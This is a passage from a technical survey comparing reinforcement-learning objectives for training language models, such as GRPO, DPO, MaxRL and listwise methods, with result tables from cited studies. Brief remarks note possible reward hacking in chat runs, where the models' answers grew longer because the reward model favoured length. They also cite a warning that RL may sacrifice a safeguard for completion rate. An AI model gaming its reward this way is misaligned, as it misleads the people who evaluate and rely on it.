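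The same paper compares MaxRL with RLOO, which uses raw differences, on mazes with a model of about 3 million parameters. RLOO with 128 answers per maze did worse than MaxRL with four, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. On GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model improved faster at first with RLOO and GRPO, but both peaked after about ten passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak. These results are good evidence for giving hard prompts more weight when the training budget is large, but weaker evidence for doing so in short runs.

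Other evidence suggests that the best weighting depends on the test. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with groups of eight. They multiplied GRPO's advantages by 0.5/√p to favour hard prompts or by 0.5/√(1 − p) to favour easy ones. This makes the factors on g⁺ − g⁻ 0.5√(1 − p) and 0.5√p, respectively. At p = 0.1, these are 0.47 and 0.16, compared with 0.30 for GRPO.

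The version that favoured hard prompts did best on the difficult AIME 2025 problems, and the version that favoured easy ones was slightly ahead on pass@1 for MATH and AMC 2023. Favouring easy prompts gave the fastest progress early in training, but favouring hard ones worked better later, so Yu and colleagues recommend shifting the emphasis from easy to hard prompts during training.

### The case for no difficulty weight

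Li and colleagues argue that the factor in front of g⁺ − g⁻ should not depend on p. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts should learn as much as it can from that success, and one that solves it nine times in ten still makes mistakes that training could correct. They therefore give every mixed group a factor of 1, as DPO does at the start of training with one pair per prompt.

A constant factor of 1 differs from MaxRL's factor mostly on easy prompts. MaxRL's factor is 0.90 when the success rate p is 0.1, but 0.10 when p is 0.9. With large groups, a constant factor maximises the sum of the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), so raising a success rate from 98 to 99 per cent counts as much as raising one from 1 to 2 per cent.

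When Li and colleagues removed the factor from GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of training questions that the model always answered correctly rose faster, and the share it always got wrong fell. By their own measure, Dr. GRPO worsens the imbalance between prompts of different difficulty, though they say it reduces the imbalance. The relative weight at p = 0.1 falls from 0.6 under GRPO to 0.36 under Dr. GRPO.

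The full method, DisCO, also drops clipping, limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies in each update, and concentrates on the wrong answers that are most likely under the model. Suppose a group has one correct answer and 100 wrong ones, only one of which scores higher than the correct one. The correct answer wins 99 per cent of the comparisons, yet a wrong answer still has the highest score. DisCO gives that wrong answer more weight than the other 99.

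Li and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. They tested each model every 200 steps and reported the best result. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, in per cent.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 59.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 44.3 | 57.5 |
| DAPO, without its filter | 47.3 | 57.0 |
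| TRPA | 47.0 | 57.8 |
| DisCO, scoring by log-likelihood | 53.3 | 62.5 |

The difficulty weight probably explains little of DisCO's large lead. TRPA applies the DPO loss to fresh answers, and Li and colleagues classify it as having no difficulty bias. TRPA still scored close to GRPO, 1.3 points higher on the smaller model and 1.4 lower on the larger one. In a separate test, restoring clipping made a simpler version of DisCO worse, so how DisCO limits updates seems to matter more than the weight.

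### Groups in which every answer gets the same score

None of these weights helps with a unanimous group, because all its advantages are zero. If the answers are independent, a group is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 per cent of groups of eight on Big-Math would be unanimous, and 17 per cent of groups of 64.

*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with this by discarding unanimous groups and sampling more prompts until the batch is full, a method it calls dynamic sampling. This keeps the number of useful prompts constant. Without it, fewer prompts would contribute to each update as the model improved, because the model would solve more of them on every attempt, and the updates would get smaller and noisier.

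Dynamic sampling, the last in a series of changes to plain GRPO, raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50 per cent. This was the largest single gain in the series, which started from 30 per cent. The gain partly reflects extra computation, since Li and colleagues estimate that the filter roughly triples the computation needed for sampling at each step. *DAPO* reports that total training time barely changed, because the model needed fewer steps and the longest answers determined how long each round of generation took.

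*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter discards hard prompts and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. Groups whose answers all get the same score contribute nothing even without the filter, so with fresh answers, dropping them makes the average update larger without changing the relative weight of the prompts. The stronger part of the objection is that the filter doesn't help the model find rare successes. *Reinforce-Ada* instead samples more answers to hard prompts, which makes a group with both successes and failures more likely.

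Discarding unanimous groups also affects how the remaining advantages should be interpreted. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that in mixed groups the mean reward tends to overestimate the success rate on hard prompts and underestimate it on easy ones. On a hard prompt, all-wrong groups are more common than all-correct ones. Dropping both kinds removes more low means than high ones, so the average of the remaining means is too high:

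average mean in mixed groups = (p − p^G)/(1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

For p = 0.1 and groups of eight, the mean score in mixed groups is 0.176 on average, so the advantages in those groups are on average 0.076 too low. If p is below 0.125, the advantages are too low in every mixed group, because even one correct answer in eight gives a mean of 0.125.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group mean is correct on average once unanimous groups are included, so without scaling, the average update over all groups still points along the correct gradient. Their correction is therefore better understood as another way to give more weight to successes on hard prompts than as a repair to the gradient.

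The correction, called HA-DW, keeps a running estimate C of the model's success rate across batches. For each group, it compares the mean reward with C and multiplies each answer's advantage by a constant and by either e^M or e^(−M), where M is the size of the difference. If the group's mean is below C, correct answers get e^M and wrong answers get e^(−M). If the mean is above C, the reverse applies. For example, if C is 0.5 and one answer in eight is correct, M is 0.375. Ignoring the constant, the correct answer's advantage then grows by 45 per cent and each wrong answer's shrinks by 31 per cent.

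Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to GRPO, GSPO and DAPO on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations, and on two coding benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.4 points. For GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, the mathematics average rose from 46.5 to 48.7 per cent. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed threshold still gave 47.8 to 48.1 per cent, so most of the gain came from the reweighting rather than from tracking the model's progress.

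### Graded scores and unreliable judges

Rescaling graded scores can hide real differences in quality. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 into advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses this example to argue against the division when scores carry graded information about quality. In its test, subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed 6 gave faster improvement and a higher peak reward than dividing by the standard deviation. The test measured the training reward, so it doesn't show that a separate judge would prefer the answers.

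The best choice also depends on what kinds of errors the scores contain. Suppose four answers should score 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but a judge mistakenly gives the worst one 1.0. The mean rises to 0.475, so the three better answers all get negative advantages, whether or not training divides by the standard deviation. An objective based on wins minus losses gives the four answers +1, −1, −3 and +3. It still rewards the worst answer most, but it also rewards the best one. Using only the order of the scores limits the damage from a large error because each comparison counts as one win or loss, however large the gap.

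Raw score differences limit the effect of small errors. If four equally good answers get scores between 0.49 and 0.51, raw differences produce a tiny update. Rescaling the scores or using only their order produces a full-sized update from the same noise, unless training treats close scores as ties. Raw differences are therefore safer when the scale is meaningful and most errors are small, but order is safer when a judge makes occasional large mistakes or uses its scale unevenly.

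### Comparing ranges of scores

An objective can also use an estimate of how reliable each score is. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer a range of plausible rewards instead of one number. A language model judges the answers, and a small labelled set shows how far scores based on its judgements tend to be from the correct ones. Conformal calibration, a statistical method, converts those errors into ranges that should contain the correct reward with a chosen probability. As the policy changes, *Range-GRPO* reweights the labelled examples to resemble the policy's current answers.

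If answer i has a range with midpoint cᵢ and half-width hᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (1/G) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (cᵢ − cⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = λ/(hᵢ + hⱼ + λ)

The difference between the midpoints sets the direction of each comparison, and wide ranges reduce its weight at a rate controlled by the constant λ. If every range is a single point, all the weights are 1 and the formula gives Dr. GRPO's advantages.

In Lee and colleagues' example, three answers have midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43. The first answer's range is 0.30 to 1.00, and the other two ranges are only 0.06 wide.

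| Answer | Correct reward | Advantage from midpoints | Advantage from ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | +0.113 | +0.082 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.007 | +0.003 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.107 | −0.085 |

The second answer is the best of the three, but training on midpoints alone would make it less likely. Its loss to the first answer is unreliable, much more so than its win over the third. Giving that loss less weight makes the second answer's advantage slightly positive. Multiplying the advantage by a single confidence factor could not have changed its sign. But the improvement is limited, because the first answer still gets by far the largest upward push.

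Lee and colleagues report an average accuracy 5.2 per cent higher than that of the best competing semi-supervised method on tasks like those in training, and 7.0 per cent higher on other tasks. These are relative gains, so if the competitor scored 50 per cent, a 5.2 per cent gain would be 2.6 percentage points.

### Pairwise judgements as rewards

Group training can use pairwise judgements instead of scores. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for role-playing dialogue, where a numerical score is hard to justify. The method randomly divides each group of answers into pairs. A judge compares each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because judges can favour whichever answer they see first. An answer that wins both times gets a positive reward, and its opponent gets a negative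 one. If the two judgements disagree, training drops both answers.

Each answer is paired with only one other, so a group of eight needs eight judgements, while comparing every pair in both orders would take 56. Using fewer comparisons makes the rewards noisier, because the second-best answer has a one-in-seven chance of being paired with the best and getting the same negative reward as the worst. If the judge is consistent, though, the basic win-or-loss rewards, averaged over many random pairings, are proportional to each answer's wins minus losses against the whole group.

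When each comparison yields only a win or a loss, the remaining rewards are always half positive and half negative, and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into +1 and −1. A narrow win then counts as much as a decisive one. Dropping inconsistent judgements partly compensates for this, since judgements are more likely to be inconsistent when two answers are close.

To discourage needless length, Cao and colleagues also give half the reward to a winner twice as long as the shortest winner in its group. They add another reward for answers that differ in meaning from the others in the group.

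They trained Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on 11,895 examples and compared the method with PPO and GRPO using numerical rewards. They report better role-playing and, on average, 30 per cent more distinct clusters of meaning within a group. The extra clusters probably come more from the diversity reward than from the pairwise judgements. They also attribute the variety to the diversity reward, and they attribute the closer match to preferences to the pairwise judgements.

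## Pairs against group scores on mathematics and code

Most published comparisons of DPO and GRPO change both the loss and the source of the answers. If GRPO does better, its loss or its fresher answers may be the reason. Separating the two effects requires at least one more run, in which DPO also trains on fresh answers.

### Programming contests in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of DPO and PPO on code in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, using programming problems from APPS and CodeContests. PPO trains on fresh answers, as GRPO does, but uses a value model instead of a group average. On APPS, the PPO reward was 10 for a program that passed all of a problem's tests and 0 for any other program.

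For ordinary DPO on CodeContests, the pairs came from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset. For iterated DPO on APPS, the model wrote five programs per problem, which were labelled by whether they passed the tests. On many problems all five failed, so a correct solution from the dataset was used as the preferred answer.

The table gives results, in per cent, for the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. The APPS columns show pass@5. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the public tests and submitted ten to the hidden tests.

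| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | – | – | – | 0.0 |
| DPO, iterated | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

DPO on fixed pairs destroyed the model's ability to program, and after one pass through the data the model wrote many meaningless fragments. This looks like an extreme case of likelihood displacement, with probability moving to text outside every pair's answers. Xu and colleagues prove that DPO's loss allows this. Every policy that reward modelling followed by PPO can reach minimises the DPO loss, but so do some policies that favour answers missing from the data.

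Fresh answers helped, but iterated DPO still did worse than the fine-tuned model in every column. This is some evidence, though not very strong, against the idea that fresh answers alone explain the success of reinforcement learning. PPO also needed a lot of tuning. With a batch size of 64 and no normalisation of advantages, it solved only 18.0 per cent of the introductory problems, little more than half of iterated DPO's score. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1 per cent, a larger batch to 42.3, and a slowly moving reference policy to 44.4. Xu and colleagues did not study DPO's settings on code in the same stepwise way. The two methods used the same problems and tests but different training answers, and the design did not equalise their compute.

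In the same paper's safety tests, however, DPO roughly matched PPO after three rounds of training on new answers. A model trained with DPO on the dataset's own pairs produced safe outputs 71.8 per cent of the time. When the model wrote new answers and a reward model labelled them, the figure rose to 86.7 per cent after one round and 99.9 per cent after three. PPO's answers were still much more helpful.

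*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), which appeared in the same month, reports that a repeated form of DPO outperformed both fine-tuning and standard DPO on reasoning problems. In each round, the latest model writes several chains of reasoning with final answers, a check marks the answers right or wrong, and DPO trains on pairs chosen from them. The loss also includes an ordinary fine-tuning term on the preferred answer, which works against likelihood displacement. Because the method adds new samples and a new loss term together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the samples.

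### Changing only how often the model refreshes

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta compared DPO and GRPO directly in 2025. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each loss in the same pipeline, on problems from NuminaMath, a collection of competition-style mathematics questions. For DPO, they drew one correct and one wrong answer at random from the model's attempts at each problem. For GRPO, they used eight attempts per problem.

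The DPO runs differed in how often they refreshed the generating model. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the reported errors in brackets.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
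| DPO, every update | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO, every update | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Offline DPO scores 4.4 points below GRPO on Math500, but this gap doesn't show an advantage for group scores, because DPO gains 5.0 points when its answers are fresh and then scores slightly higher than GRPO. On the larger NuminaMath test, fresh answers add 3.2 points to DPO, which puts it 0.8 points above GRPO. For comparison, the best and worst of the eight offline losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested on mathematics were about two points apart.

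The errors in brackets probably show the spread between single passes through the 500 problems, although Lanchantin and colleagues call them standard errors over 50 random seeds. The score from one pass can't have a standard deviation above 2.2 points, so the standard error of an average over 50 passes should be at most 0.3. If the brackets do show the spread between passes, the gap of 0.6 between online DPO and GRPO could be a real difference between these two trained models. Repeating the training could still reverse it, because the errors don't cover variation between training runs.

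Refreshing every 100 updates works as well as refreshing after every update, which may be the most useful result in practice. Developers can generate answers for 100 updates in parallel without waiting for the latest model. This saves more time with larger models, because generation takes up a larger share of their training time.

### What this comparison matches

The mathematics runs used the same starting model, problem set, checker, learning rate and batch size, but differed in how they handled the reference policy. The offline run kept it fixed, while the semi-online and online DPO runs replaced it whenever they refreshed the generating model. Part of the 5-point gain may therefore come from updating the reference. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in online DPO, the answers sometimes became very short and accuracy fell. Short answers were more often correct early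 in training, and the model kept shortening them until they were too short to be useful.

The moving reference also makes online DPO much more like GRPO. When the reference equals the current policy, DPO gives every pair the same weight, so on average it pushes in the same direction on each problem as a group update. The version of GRPO in this experiment did not divide by the standard deviation or by answer length. Lanchantin and colleagues tried dividing by length and found it less stable. Apart from a weak KL penalty, the two methods therefore differ mainly in how much weight they give hard and easy problems, so their similar scores are roughly what the theory predicts. The semi-online runs, which did just as well, test DPO's own loss better because the policy moves away from the reference for up to 100 updates and the weights on the pairs change.

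GRPO computes gradients for eight answers to each problem and DPO for two, so DPO needs less computation and memory per step. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to make use of the other answers in DPO by averaging its loss over every pair of a correct and a wrong answer, but the results barely changed. Adding the GRPO loss to this version made no substantial difference, and neither did adding the fine-tuning term from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They explain that the fine-tuning term had little to correct because the preferred answers were not losing much probability.

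### Instruction following

A second set of runs used requests with no single correct answer, which people had sent to ChatGPT. A reward model scored the answers. GRPO trained on the scores, and DPO trained on the highest-scoring answer against the lowest. All the runs kept the reference policy fixed, so the source of the answers was the only difference between offline and online DPO in this set. The table gives scores on two benchmarks that a language model judges.

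| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge | ArenaHard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every update | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every update | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Fresh answers helped even more than in mathematics, adding 30 points to DPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on ArenaHard. The two online methods each won on one benchmark, by 8 and 4 points. Both gaps are larger than the reported errors, so the loss may matter more when rewards are graded and the reference stays fixed. But DPO and GRPO also had different KL settings, so it is hard to say whether the loss or those settings produced the gaps. Some of the improvement for all the online methods may be reward hacking, because the reward model gave long answers higher scores and the models' answers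 grew longer.

The choice of prompts mattered more for mathematics than the choice of loss. Online DPO on the chat requests alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. Training on both kinds of prompt gave 57.3 per cent on Math500 and a higher ArenaHard score, 57.1, than training on chat requests alone.

### Other comparisons on mathematics

The DisCO experiments give some independent evidence that freshness matters more. Their TRPA baseline, which applies the DPO loss to fresh answers, scored about as well as GRPO.

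Truong and colleagues' results on tool use are harder to reconcile with this view. Their DPO runs also sampled from the current policy, but scored 10 to 12 points below their version of GRPO on AIME 2024 and GAIA. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there is about three problems. Long sequences of tool calls may also reveal differences between the methods that short answers don't.

Another comparison provides less evidence about the loss. Li found that SGRPO, a group method, scored 8.9 points higher than DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and presents this as partly contradicting the theory that GRPO and DPO are equivalent. But that theory concerns one update on the same answers, so it is consistent with large differences after a full training run, especially if the runs use different answers.

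*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on similar amounts of data, using 1,200 ready-made preference pairs for DPO and about as many GSM8K questions for GRPO. The two methods still learned from different answers, because in GRPO the model generates its own during training. The paper also used the same hyperparameters for every model size and acknowledges that they may not suit every size. This design can show which complete procedure works better at those settings, but not whether the difference comes from the loss.

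### Group training on old answers

Lanchantin and colleagues did not run GRPO on old answers, because they considered the theory for that case unclear. The usual justification for GRPO is the policy gradient, which assumes that the answers come from the current policy. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, offer a justification without that assumption. "Off-policy" means training on answers that the current policy did not generate. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, and the group-relative version subtracts the group's mean reward:

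update = (1/G) Σᵢ (rᵢ − mean(r)) × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Their derivation starts from reward minus drift, with the current policy π_now as the reference and a constant τ in place of β. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy is π_now × e^(r/τ), rescaled to sum to 1. Let gᵢⱼ be the log-ratio of answer i to its probability under π_now, minus the same log-ratio for answer j. Under the best policy, every pair of answers satisfies

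gᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ)/τ

The next step turns this condition into a loss on pairs. Leaving out constants,

loss = Σ (gᵢⱼ − (rᵢ − rⱼ)/τ)², over all pairs

This resembles IPO's squared loss, except that the target gap for each pair depends on the difference between the two rewards. With τ = 2, for example, the target gap is 0.5 for answers scoring 1 and 0, and 0.05 for answers scoring 1 and 0.9.

The last step takes a single gradient step on this loss. At that moment the policy still equals π_now, so every gᵢⱼ is zero, and each pair contributes

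(2/τ) × (rᵢ − rⱼ) × (∇ log π(yᵢ | x) − ∇ log π(yⱼ | x))

Adding these terms over all pairs gives a multiple of the group-relative update. The group method is therefore a pairwise method that takes one step towards its targets, makes the new policy the reference and sets new targets. The derivation does not depend on where the answers came from, so they could come from an older copy of the model, another model or a fixed dataset.

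This doesn't mean that training on any set of answers leads to a good policy. Yao and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where the training data never change:

| Answer | Reward | Share of the data | Reward minus mean | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | −0.58 | −0.174 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.22 | +0.132 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | +0.42 | +0.042 |

The total push on an answer is its share multiplied by the difference between its reward and the mean. C is the best answer, but B is six times as common and its reward is half as far above the mean, so B gets three times the push. With fixed data, the pushes stay the same at every step, and the policy ends up always answering B.

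Sampling fresh answers from the current model would correct this. B would still gain at first, but as A disappeared, the mean reward would rise above 0.8, and B's advantage would turn negative while C's stayed positive. The baseline changes with the model's answers, so an answer that was better than average early in training gets no further support once the average rises above its reward. This is one reason why fresh answers can matter more than the form of the loss.

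### Clipping and importance sampling

GRPO's clipping and its probability ratio, a form of importance sampling, could both help when training on answers generated by an older version of the model. Yao and colleagues tested the two features separately on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In one setting, they refreshed the generating model every 16 steps and added a further delay of 8 steps.

Removing the ratio from the update made almost no difference as long as clipping remained. Without clipping, plain REINFORCE collapsed. Widening the clipping limits from 20 per cent each way to 60 per cent down and 200 per cent up sped up training without making it unstable. However, the faster settings were less stable in a stress test in which all the answers came from the starting model. This fits the derivation, which assumes that each step is a small move from the current policy, so something has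 to keep the steps small.

Other methods limit the drift differently. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, penalises the square of each answer's log-ratio. Meta's AsymRE sets the baseline slightly below the group's mean, so every sampled answer gets a small extra push upwards. Yao and colleagues show that this push works like a penalty for straying from the model that wrote the answers.

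The derivation also allows giving some pairs more weight than others or dropping some low-scoring answers. Either change would bias the policy gradient, but in the pairwise view it only changes which comparisons count most. In the GSM8K tests, dropping poor answers or giving good ones more weight worked about as well as clipping with wide limits.

Yao and colleagues don't prove that their updates improve the policy or that training converges, and their experiments use only answers from older versions of the same model. Their work still makes it harder to describe DPO as the offline method and GRPO as the online one, since both can use either source of answers. A complete test would train models with each loss on each source. Lanchantin and colleagues covered three of these four combinations, and the stress test covers the fourth, but with a different model and without a DPO run for comparison.

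### Making programs run faster

*Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods on the efficiency of code as well as its correctness. The model receives a programming problem, an existing solution, and the solution's measured running time and memory use. It writes an improved version, a sandbox runs and measures it, and the better of the two programs becomes the input for the next round. Du and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B for this task in three ways and tested it on 300 problems.

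The table shows results after four rounds. The first column shows the percentage of programs that passed all the tests. The others show the average percentage of human solutions that the model's program matched or beat.

| Training | Correct | Time | Memory | Time and memory combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 48.3 | 26.6 | 24.4 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 51.7 | 28.5 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| GRPO | 57.0 | 40.8 | 40.7 | 33.5 |

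GRPO solved 16 more of the 300 problems correctly than DPO, a lead that could partly be chance. Its 12-point leads on time and memory are more convincing. The GRPO model also kept improving, and after ten rounds 61.7 per cent of its programs were correct. The fine-tuned model stayed at 48.7 per cent, and DPO's results levelled off.

The design leaves several possible reasons for this:

| | DPO | GRPO |
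|---|---|---|
| Starting model | The fine-tuned model | The base model, after brief training on 2,071 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Training data | 90,864 pairs of existing solutions | 984 problems, with new programs from the model |
| Information about efficiency | Which program was better | How much the program had improved |
| Reasoning before the code | Not part of the training pairs | Required by the reward |

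The DPO and GRPO runs used different answers and starting points, and the design did not equalise compute. Du and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage to learning from the measured performance of its own programs, and one of their tests supports this. When they removed the measurements from the prompt, the GRPO model's score for time fell by 6.7 points and the DPO model's by only 1.1. The GRPO model had apparently learned to use the measurements. DPO training on the model's own measured programs might have taught it this too, but the experiment didn't include such a run.

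GRPO's exploration produced more very slow programs as well as more very fast ones. After eight rounds, 8.0 per cent of its programs were faster than every human solution, the highest share of any model in the comparison, including OpenAI's o4-mini. But another 7.3 per cent were correct and slower than every human solution, compared with at most 1 per cent for each of the other models.

### Recipes that use both

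Many developers use both pairs and group scores. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, describes fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical stages of recent training recipes, and GRPO as a widely used algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage.

*What Broke & Why* explains the order of training stages for a web agent. Fine-tuning comes first because reinforcement learning has nothing to score until the model can produce valid attempts. DPO comes second because taste and safety are matters of preference, and the guide warns that reinforcement learning may otherwise sacrifice politeness or a safeguard for a slightly higher completion rate. The last stage uses GSPO, a relative of GRPO, and is the most expensive and fragile. On this account, pairs and group scores do different jobs. The argument is plausible, but it is practical advice rather than an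 experimental result.

Some recipes leave out the DPO stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a model, one for direct answers and one for long reasoning. Both go straight from fine-tuning to a variant of GRPO. The developers explain that a program can check the answer to every prompt in their training data, so they don't need a reward model, whose errors could overwhelm the training signal.

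In *DEONTICBENCH*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) tested the stages separately. In their benchmark, models apply written rules, such as tax law or an airline's baggage policy, to a particular case, and can do so by writing a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by fine-tuning on correct programs, then DPO, then Dr. GRPO with five answers per prompt, a recipe modelled partly on Olmo 3's. They also trained versions without DPO, Dr. GRPO or both.

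The table shows scores on the hardest cases when the prompt included worked examples. The first two columns are accuracy in per cent, and the next three are macro-F1, which averages performance over the possible answers. The last column is the plain average of the five scores.

| Training | Tax amounts | Baggage fees | Tax, yes or no | Immigration appeals | Housing law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
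| Fine-tuning | 1.3 | 53.5 | 41.6 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 34.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 4.1 | 58.0 | 43.1 | 45.7 | 44.2 | 39.0 |
| Fine-tuning, Dr. GRPO | 5.4 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 37.3 |
| All three | 4.8 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 46.4 | 43.0 | 41.7 |

The full recipe has the highest average, and each later stage seems to help with or without the other. But the test sets are small, with 28 to 80 cases each, and most of the 95 per cent intervals extend 10 to 20 points either side of the score. Almost all the differences between the later stages are well within those intervals.

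The order also changes with the prompt. When the model had to write a program without worked examples, the averages were 26.7 for fine-tuning with DPO, 28.5 with Dr. GRPO and 28.1 with both. When it had to answer directly, fine-tuning alone had the highest average, at 32.7, and the full recipe had the lowest, at 29.7. The later stages trained the model only to write programs, and that ability may not have carried over to direct answers.

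These runs can't show which loss is better, because the stages differed in much more than the loss. DPO made one pass over fixed pairs, each containing a reference program and an output from the untrained model. It used a very low learning rate and adjusted a small set of added parameters. Dr. GRPO made five passes with fresh programs, used a learning rate almost 30 times as high and adjusted 16 times as many added parameters per layer. Its reward also gave up to 0.2 points to programs that failed to run but had the right kind of structure, and DPO's pairs don't contain that information.

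## Lists against group scores, and how many answers to compare

The LiPO experiments applied listwise losses to answers that the fine-tuned model had written before training began. GRPO samples new answers throughout training, so a fair comparison must also use new answers for the listwise loss. Qu and colleagues ran this comparison with Listwise Policy Optimization (LPO), which uses the same groups, rewards and amount of computation as a group method and changes only the rule that turns a group's scores into an update.

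### How Listwise Policy Optimization trains

In each round, a frozen copy of the current policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. A checker scores them, and LPO sets the target shares with a softmax of the rewards divided by a temperature τ. Training then moves the policy's shares, which start out equal, towards the targets. If a round has several updates, LPO recalculates the policy's shares before each one but keeps the targets fixed.

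Suppose one of eight answers is correct and τ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.33. Each answer starts with a share of 0.125. The target share is 0.75 for the correct answer and 0.04 for each wrong one.

The forward-KL version gives each answer a coefficient equal to its target share minus its current share. The coefficient is +0.62 for the correct answer and −0.09 for each wrong one. These coefficients always lie between −1 and 1, sum to zero, and shrink to zero as the policy reaches the target. The forward divergence is large when an answer's share falls far below its target, so this version keeps probability on several good answers.

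The reverse-KL version starts with the same coefficients as GRPO, +0.33 and −0.05, but pushes an answer's share back toward its target once it has gone past. It also implicitly rewards spreading the shares out.

### Fifteen comparisons

Qu and colleagues compared both versions with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. To keep the comparison fair, they matched τ to the scaling in each baseline: the group's standard deviation for GRPO, 1 for Dr. GRPO and the mean reward for MaxRL. All main runs used groups of eight and no KL penalty.

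| Task | Model | Training problems | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, a logic puzzle with numbers | Qwen3 4B | 2,000 | 1 if correct, 0.1 for the right format only |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 7,500 | Right or wrong |
| Programming (PRIME) | Qwen3 1.7B | 25,300 | Share of tests passed |
| Geometry with diagrams | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 2,100 | As for Countdown |

The evaluation compared each version of LPO with three baselines on five combinations of model and task, for 15 comparisons per version. On pass@1, the forward and reverse versions each beat the baseline in 13 comparisons. On pass@k, the forward version beat it in all 15 and the reverse version in 11.

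These counts come from training curves. LPO's advantage is less consistent in the final mathematics scores. The table gives these scores as percentages, where pass@1 is averaged over six benchmarks and pass@k, with k set to 4 or 32, is averaged over four.

| Model and scaling | Pass@1, baseline | Forward | Reverse | Pass@k, baseline | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 32.5 | 35.3 | 35.0 | 42.1 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
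| 1.7B, Dr. GRPO | 32.2 | 33.4 | 32.9 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 43.9 |
| 1.7B, MaxRL | 32.4 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 42.8 | 45.6 | 45.0 |
| 8B, GRPO | 47.6 | 50.3 | 48.7 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| 8B, Dr. GRPO | 49.1 | 49.5 | 47.7 | 60.4 | 59.4 | 56.9 |
| 8B, MaxRL | 48.6 | 50.5 | 50.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 60.3 |

The forward version still beats its baseline on pass@1 in every row, but on the larger model Dr. GRPO has a higher pass@k than either version of LPO. A single benchmark can also move these averages a lot. The forward version's 3.8-point lead over GRPO on the larger model's pass@k comes entirely from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems, where it scored 95.1 against GRPO's 79.1. On the other three benchmarks, it was slightly behind GRPO on average. The scores have no error ranges, so it is hard to say how many of the smaller gaps would appear again in a second run.

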